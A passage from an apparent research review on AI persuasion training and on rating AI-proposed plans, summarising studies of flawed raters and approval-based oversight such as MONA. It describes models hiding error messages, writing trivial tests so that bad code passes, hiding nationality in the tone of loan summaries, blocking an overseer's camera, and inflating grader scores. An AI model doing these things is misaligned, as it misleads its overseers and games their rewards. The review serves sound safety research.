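Training a model to persuade does not always make it more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) showed political texts to 835 people in the US. They started with a model that had stopped refusing to write persuasively after being trained on conspiracy material. Further fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, the opposite of the UK finding on imitation. A final stage trained the model to prefer arguments that had changed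 people's minds more, but this had no detectable further effect (0.03). They measured attitudes and not accuracy, so their results can't show whether the more persuasive texts were less truthful.

### Advisers who are consistently wrong

Political opinions have no answer key, so the UK study could check a model's supporting claims but not its conclusions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 two-option questions with definite answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered all of them, said how confident they were, and then discussed five with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. In most conditions the adviser was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, instructed to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to say false things.

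Over the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, always wrong or right half the time. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers then looked at how often people switched to its answer:

| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each discussion | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
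| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust a bad adviser only when someone told them the right answers. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on the fifth discussion. Even with feedback, people who were unsure followed the bad adviser 61% of the time, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and those in the first three experiments were psychology students, so people with more at stake might be more careful.

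True claims were more persuasive in some conditions. Jones and colleagues pooled the discussions in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant and its track record could not bias the comparison. The adviser persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. According to their statistical model, the gap was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Most of the gap came from confident people who were already right and kept their answers.

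The advantage also depended on conversation. When the adviser sent only a one-line hint with its answer, people were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. In a full discussion, a false position could lead to contradictions, or the participant could spot a bad argument.

These percentages are the true and false positive rates of an audience that starts out disagreeing, so they show how much a model rewarded for changing minds would gain from being right. With an unsure audience, switching from the wrong answer to the right one would raise the model's chance of success by about 1 percentage point. The model would therefore have almost no incentive to give correct advice to the people who most need it. It would have more incentive with confident people, but 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

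Part of the advantage may come from AI advisers' tendency to concede when assigned a false position. They abandoned their position in 8% of conversations where it was false, and in only one of 1,467 where it was true. Without those concessions, the 10-point gap fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5, used in the last experiment, never conceded. Training on persuasion would probably remove such concessions, since a model that concedes rarely persuades people of its assigned position.

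In the last experiment, people also played the adviser. They persuaded others 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap between truth and falsehood appeared smaller for GPT-5, as one would expect if skill can make up for a bad case, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nobody had trained these advisers to persuade, so the study shows how people respond to such advice, not what training on their responses would produce.

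### Whether simulated audiences predict human ones

The largest increases in fabrication come from an experiment in which a model simulated the audience. Neither Wei and colleagues nor El and Zou tested their trained models on people, and both teams list the simulated audience as a limitation. The earlier work on training from user feedback has the same limitation because it also used simulated users.

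Some evidence suggests that simulations can work. El and Zou cite a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's predictions of 476 effects from 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tested an AI persuader in debates against people and against simulations based on those people's profiles. The persuader scored about as well against the simulations as against the people. However, a judge model gave all the scores, which may have understated the differences between the two audiences.

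*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) collects several other comparisons from earlier research that went worse. Simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. Two headline studies found errors in opposite directions, which are hard to correct for. In one, simulated readers exaggerated the effect of rewriting a headline. In the other, raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect that headlines had on real readers.

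Simulated users can also react more strongly to errors than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged something the user believed, and compares the user's next message with a simulated one. A simulator built on a GPT model disputed the assistant's position 21% of the time when the assistant was correct and 49% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. Training against that simulator would penalize errors far more than real users do, so it could make persuasion training look safer than it is. The courtroom experiment probably has the opposite bias, because its juror was told to believe all the evidence.

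Simulated tests of persuasion don't agree well with each other either. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models. For the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the five most advanced models, it was zero. In the two tests where the researchers tried using a different model as the audience, this changed the rankings much less than changing the task did.

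Much of the disagreement came from what the models were willing to do. One test asked models to argue for false claims, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored low because it corrected the claim instead in 64% of its answers. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the answers that argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, well above the median of 63%. A low score on such a test can therefore mean that a model is unwilling to mislead, and training that rewards persuasion could remove that unwillingness without reducing its ability to persuade.

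None of these comparisons involved a persuader trained against the simulated audience. A simulation can match people on ordinary messages but respond differently from people to messages that training has shaped to exploit it. Similarly, the small reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment tracked the large one only until optimization went too far. The UK study avoids this problem because its reward model learned from people and the researchers tested the selected replies on people. Like the simulated experiments, it found more persuasion and less accuracy, but its loss of accuracy was far smaller than the courtroom experiment's sixfold rise in fabrication. Researchers could test how much of that rise depends on the simulated juror by giving the trained prosecutor's speeches to human jurors, some with the evidence list and some without it.

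## What the findings imply for rating plans

Rating a plan means scoring it from its description, before anyone knows how it will turn out. People then use the score to choose which plan to follow, or as the reward for training the model that writes the plans. A company might ask a model for ten ways to cut delivery times and carry out the one its managers rate highest. It might also train the model on thousands of such ratings.

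A person can rate a plan, or a model can rate it using its own judgment. More ambitiously, a model could predict whether a better-informed person would approve the plan, such as someone who had studied it for a month or had seen its results. Informed approval is a better target, but the model needs examples of informed ratings to learn from. Without them, it can only extrapolate from the ratings of ordinary raters, including their mistakes.

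The training experiments on quiz answers, programs and persuasive messages did not involve plans, so applying their results to plan rating is an inference.

### From answers to plans

Someone rating a plan sees a description of it, not its consequences, and hears about it only from the proposer. No answer key exists when the rater gives the score, and selection on the score is strong. Under similar conditions, training on ratings of answers often made them more convincing without making them more correct, so one would expect the same for plans.

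By definition, raters can't see a plan's consequences when they rate it, which makes plans harder to rate than most quiz answers. Raters in the 2024 reading task had the passage, and in the later rerun correctness rose once the models had the full story too. Nobody can supply the equivalent information for a plan, because the events haven't happened yet. Raters can still check many things, such as whether the budget adds up, whether the plan respects the stated limits, and whether a step needs something that only a later step will produce.

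A developer can add a critic to argue against the model that proposes a plan. In the mathematics experiments, an opposing critic made an AI judge harder to exploit. Debate may help less with plans, though, because much of its benefit on reading questions came from verified quotations, and no quotation can show how a plan will turn out. Showing the rater several plans from one model doesn't replace a critic, since the model has the same incentive to leave out the weak points of each.

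The lack of an answer key is a familiar problem in automated science. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that nobody can check whether a hypothesis is correct when a system proposes it, so ratings of novelty and plausibility are used instead. But unlike most quiz answers, many plans can eventually be judged by their results. The company will know within months whether deliveries got faster. In the earlier shopping experiments, feedback given after simulated consequences led to better advice than immediate feedback did. Real outcomes are harder to use because they arrive slowly, depend on luck and execution as well as the plan's quality, and exist only for plans that somebody chose. A company that always follows its top-rated plan never finds out whether the rejected ones would have worked better.

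The strength of selection varies most from case to case. It ranges from weak, as in choosing the best of three plans, to strong, as in training a model for thousands of steps on a rater's scores.

A policy also has more room to improve on plans than on many quiz questions. In several of the experiments on answers, the policy could hardly become more correct. It can improve a plan gradually, by adding a missing control or dropping a wasteful step, and raters can see many of these improvements. Training on approval should therefore produce some real gains, at least until the visible improvements run out.

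### A rater who sees only part of the picture

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out mathematically what training on human feedback favours when the evaluator sees only part of what happens. In their model, the evaluator forms a belief about everything that could have happened given the visible part, then scores the average value of those possibilities. Training pushes the policy towards whatever looks best under that belief.

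The overestimation error is the amount by which a course of events looks better than it is, and it counts as zero when events look worse than they are. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. Averaged over everything a policy does,

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error.

When each output is either right or wrong and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it, the overestimation error is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted.

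If the policy that looks best is not actually the best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so it must have a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error, or both. Lang and colleagues define two such problems, neither of which requires the model to intend anything. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better by increasing the overestimation error. In overjustification, a policy reduces the underestimation error but also lowers its true value. Their example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work to an adviser, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

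Both can happen with plans. Suppose a sound plan is worth 10 points, a plan with a certain weakness is worth 2, and a rater can't tell them apart unless the description mentions the weakness. When the description doesn't mention it, a trusting rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the plan has the weakness and values the plan at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 points. A suspicious rater puts the chance at 90% and values the plan at 2.8 points.

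| Rater | Plan | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Modest plan that states its drawbacks | 6 | 6 |
| Trusting | Plan with the weakness left out | 2 | 8 |
| Suspicious | Sound plan, plainly described | 10 | 2.8 |
| Suspicious | Sound plan with a costly demonstration added | 7 | 7 |

If the proposer has no sound plan, the trusting rater picks the plan with the omitted weakness and ends up 4 points worse off than with the modest plan (deceptive inflation). The rater would choose the modest plan only if they thought an omission was more than 50% likely. With the suspicious rater, a proposer that does have a sound plan gets a better score by giving up 3 points to prove it (overjustification). Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace one loss with another.

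Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. It loses 5 points for a visible failure and 5 + *r* for a hidden one. When the log shows nothing, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. Hiding errors scores better as long as the user puts the chance of a hidden failure below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83% if *r* is 1. In small simulations, the trained policy switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly at this threshold.

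The gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly, a case that Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic. A developer could instead include a model of what the evaluator can see in the training. When Lang and colleagues did this in four toy cases where ordinary training had gone wrong, the training led to the best action in three. This method requires knowing what evaluators believe after each observation, which nobody knows for real raters.

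The theory describes where training leads with unlimited data but doesn't estimate how fast a real policy gets there. Lang and colleagues also assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, and they set aside AI systems that tell people how their own actions turned out. This omission is central to rating plans, because the proposer supplies the plan's description and can shape it more easily than a log file.

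### When stronger selection gains nothing

If rating errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, picking the top-rated plan always brings some gain in quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the gain can vanish when errors are heavy-tailed (occasionally enormous). Their theorem assumes that a score is true quality plus an independent error, and that the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality. Under these conditions, as the score needed for acceptance rises, the average quality of accepted items falls back to the average of all items.

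For example, let quality be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and let the chance that the error exceeds *x* be 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. The following figures are a calculation from these assumptions and do not describe any real rater:

| Rating a plan must exceed | Share of plans that pass | Gain in average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

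Mild selection works quite well here, but extreme selection is nearly useless. No plan has a quality anywhere near 100, so a plan can get a rating of 100 only through an enormous error, and an error that large raises a bad plan's rating to 100 about as easily as a good one's.

Kwa and colleagues show that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy may not limit the damage when errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can produce hugely overrated outputs just often enough to greatly raise its average score, while hardly changing its behaviour otherwise.

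Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy-tailed errors in the two reward models they tested. They looked at scores for 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 chatbot responses, and searched for text with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But light tails guarantee a gain only if errors are unrelated to quality, and they think real errors probably are related to it. In one of their examples, the rater makes normally distributed errors about middling items and none about very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling items, and strong selection again gains nothing.

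How much of this applies to plans depends on the rating scale and on how much the plans differ in value. A rating from 1 to 10 cannot contain an enormous error, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. But when a few plans are worth a hundred times the typical one, as may be true of some investments, quality has a heavy tail of its own. The theorem's condition may then fail, and strong selection could be worthwhile, but a capped rating would not separate the exceptional plans from the many good ones that also score 10.

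### Research ideas before and after someone carries them out

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compares ratings of research proposals, which are a kind of plan, with ratings of the finished work. In an earlier experiment, experts had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human researchers and some from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si, Hashimoto and Yang then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, using 24 ideas from the AI and 19 from people. The participants chose topics they knew and were randomly assigned an idea within them. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers rated the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

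These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Measure | AI ideas, before and after | Human ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 to 4.73 | 4.91 to 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 to 3.90 | 4.40 to 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 to 4.13 | 4.83 to 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 to 3.41 | 4.60 to 3.97 |

The AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone carried them out. Afterwards, the AI's scores fell significantly more on all four and ended up lower than the human scores, but none of those final differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people overrated the AI's ideas more than the human ones when judging from descriptions, but it only weakly suggests that the AI's ideas were actually worse.

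One AI idea, on making models adapt to different cultures, promised a study with native speakers, which a reviewer of the description found exciting. The researcher who carried it out had an AI model do the judging instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human studies this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Excluding those six does not change the conclusions, so over-ambitious promises explain only a little of the fall.

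Si and colleagues attribute more of it to what reviewers could consider. Many who read only a description of an idea assumed the method would work. Those who saw results could tell when it hadn't, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

The study did not train the agent on the reviewers' ratings, so it can't show that optimizing for approval widens the gap. It measures how much raters already misjudged ideas from two kinds of proposer. It also can't distinguish ideas that were written persuasively from ideas that seemed promising but failed. The most worrying result for selecting ideas is that ratings given before an idea was carried out were mostly weak predictors of ratings given afterwards. For excitement about the AI's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, although 24 ideas are too few to conclude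 much from that.

### Training a model on ratings of its plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ratings of its research plans. They used language models to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan for each goal should meet. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote plans without seeing the requirements, and a frozen copy of the same model used them to grade the plans. The reward was the share of requirements that a plan met without breaking any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding wasted effort. Plans grew longer and longer in early runs, so the researchers penalized any plan over 750 words.

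They then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from before and after training on 100 goals, with three experts for each goal.

| Question | How often experts chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| More likely to lead to good results | 73.4% |
| More thorough and rigorous | 72.5% |
| Clearer about what to do | 43.7% |
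| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is evidence that training on a model's ratings can produce plans that experts prefer, and a score for meeting requirements is harder to attribute to persuasive writing than a general impression is. But nobody carried out any of the plans. The 73.4% is a forecast by people reading descriptions, and that kind of judgment proved too generous to AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study. Descriptions also tend to hide how feasible a plan is, and the trained model lost on feasibility.

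Goel and colleagues tracked training using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, as a second grader. Both graders' scores rose at first, but after about step 120 the training grader's scores kept rising while the stronger grader's began to diverge. Plans from late in training contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training grader's scores. On cost and effort, the training grader's scores rose while the stronger grader's fell. The researchers used the model from step 100, so the experts never saw plans from the later stage, when persuasiveness would be most likely to increase faster than quality.

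Their grader used a list of requirements drawn from research that other people had already finished. Most plan raters lack this advantage, and a rater of truly new plans would have no such list.

Work from 2026 has mostly improved the ratings or replaced them with results. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several AI judges scored 72 research ideas. The strongest judge's scores (GPT-6 Astra) correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, about the same as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57). Agreement was lowest on whether an idea was sound. A developer could apparently replace the experts with that judge at little loss, but matching the experts shows little about a judge's accuracy if experts cannot tell from a description which ideas will work.

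Other researchers have trained models to predict results directly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a system read descriptions of two ideas and picked the one that had performed better 64.4% of the time, well above human experts. It did about as well (63.6%) on unpublished ideas from a project in which researchers carried out 35 ideas. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that the best predictions for research ideas so far have come from models fine-tuned on past outcomes. This work is the closest anyone has come to predicting informed approval. But nobody had written the ideas to impress the predictor, and its accuracy could fall once a proposer is trained to score well with it.

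Researchers could settle whether the findings apply to plans by training a model on ratings of its plans, then carrying out a random sample of the plans it wrote before and after training. No one appears to have published this experiment.

### Approving each step instead of rewarding the outcome

One argument for rating plans is that an AI agent rewarded for measured results may learn to interfere with the measurement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, propose rewarding each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

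In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's score for a step includes later rewards, so it can learn to give up some reward now for a larger one ten steps later. With MONA, training counts only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent can still follow long plans, but only because the overseer can see the point of each step.

This removes what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps, neither of which would increase the reward alone. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then poor programs that passed them. MONA did not reward the test-writing step for the program's later success on those tests. The measured reward was lower, but the programs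 did better on a separate set of good tests.

In another experiment, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, making an English applicant's finances sound worse than a Welsh applicant's identical finances.

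MONA does not prevent undesirable single steps that the overseer likes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and give sycophancy as an example. Their analysis shows that the agent gains nothing by influencing later rewards, but still gains by influencing the current approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. They add that letting the agent argue for its action before the overseer rates it could make this worse. In plan rating, the rater usually has only the agent's account of its action.

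Step size matters for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If someone approves a fifty-page plan at once, the whole plan is a single step, and any trick inside it is a single-step trick. MONA therefore protects more when people approve small pieces than when they approve whole strategies.

In the loan task, the hidden signals came back when the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model would do next. They therefore reject feedback based on simulated consequences, the remedy from the shopping experiments, even though showing the overseer real or simulated results might improve its judgment. They would keep approval based on foresight and use other methods against single-step tricks.

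Which approach is better depends on whether a plan can affect how people measure its success. The shopping assistant could not change whether a television had a particular screen, so looking at the outcome corrected the rating with little risk. An agent that runs a sales campaign and also writes the sales report could make the outcome look good by how it writes the report. Delegating to a better forecaster does not avoid this problem. Farquhar and colleagues note that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality signal and correctly forecast a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the trick without understanding it. A model trained to predict measured success has the same flaw, but one trained to predict what an informed person would approve does not necessarily have it.

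Their experiments offer limited evidence about imperfect overseers. In a small grid world, where an agent could block a camera to score twice, MONA still worked with noisy approval if training looked a few steps further ahead. But the noise was random, so this didn't test approval that is biased towards persuasive work. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the same grid world but replaced exact approval with approval that a model had learned from examples. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original results with exact approval. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, whereas the original used about a million, so it had probably learned too little to do the task or to cheat.

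MONA also reduces performance when the agent knows better than the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for agents whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

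### Light and heavy selection

A weak rater can still improve the choice among a few plans enough to justify reading them all. If ratings and quality are both normally distributed, a rater that picks the better of two plans 64% of the time, like the outcome predictor, produces ratings that correlate with quality at about 0.44. Choosing the best of five plans by those ratings raises quality by about 0.5 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.2 for a perfect rater.

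Choosing from five outputs also limits the harm, because it can make a trick that fools the rater at most five times as common, whereas training has no such limit. In the research-plan experiment, experts preferred the plans produced after 100 training steps, but signs that the grader was being fooled appeared soon after.

Light selection is safe only if higher ratings generally go with better plans. If the negative correlation for excitement in Si and colleagues' study were real, even picking the more exciting of two AI ideas would do harm. Many light choices can also add up to heavy selection over a year if a company records which plans its managers pick and trains its next model on those records.

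A developer could use real outcomes to decide when to stop, but measuring them can take a lot of work. Carrying out the 43 research ideas took experts about 4,400 hours. Where computers can do the work, it takes little enough human effort that real outcomes can replace ratings altogether. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that implements ideas for training language models and scores them by the results. Ten rounds of searching for better ideas produced a method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for the standard one. Reinforcement learning on the same results worked poorly because the model narrowed to a few kinds of idea. Measured results also need protection. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes keeping the code that measures success in a file that the system cannot read or change.

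When measuring the outcome of every plan would take too long or cost too much, a developer can still carry out a small random sample of the plans. The sample has to include plans that the raters rejected, because otherwise the developer would never find good plans that were rejected for being badly described.
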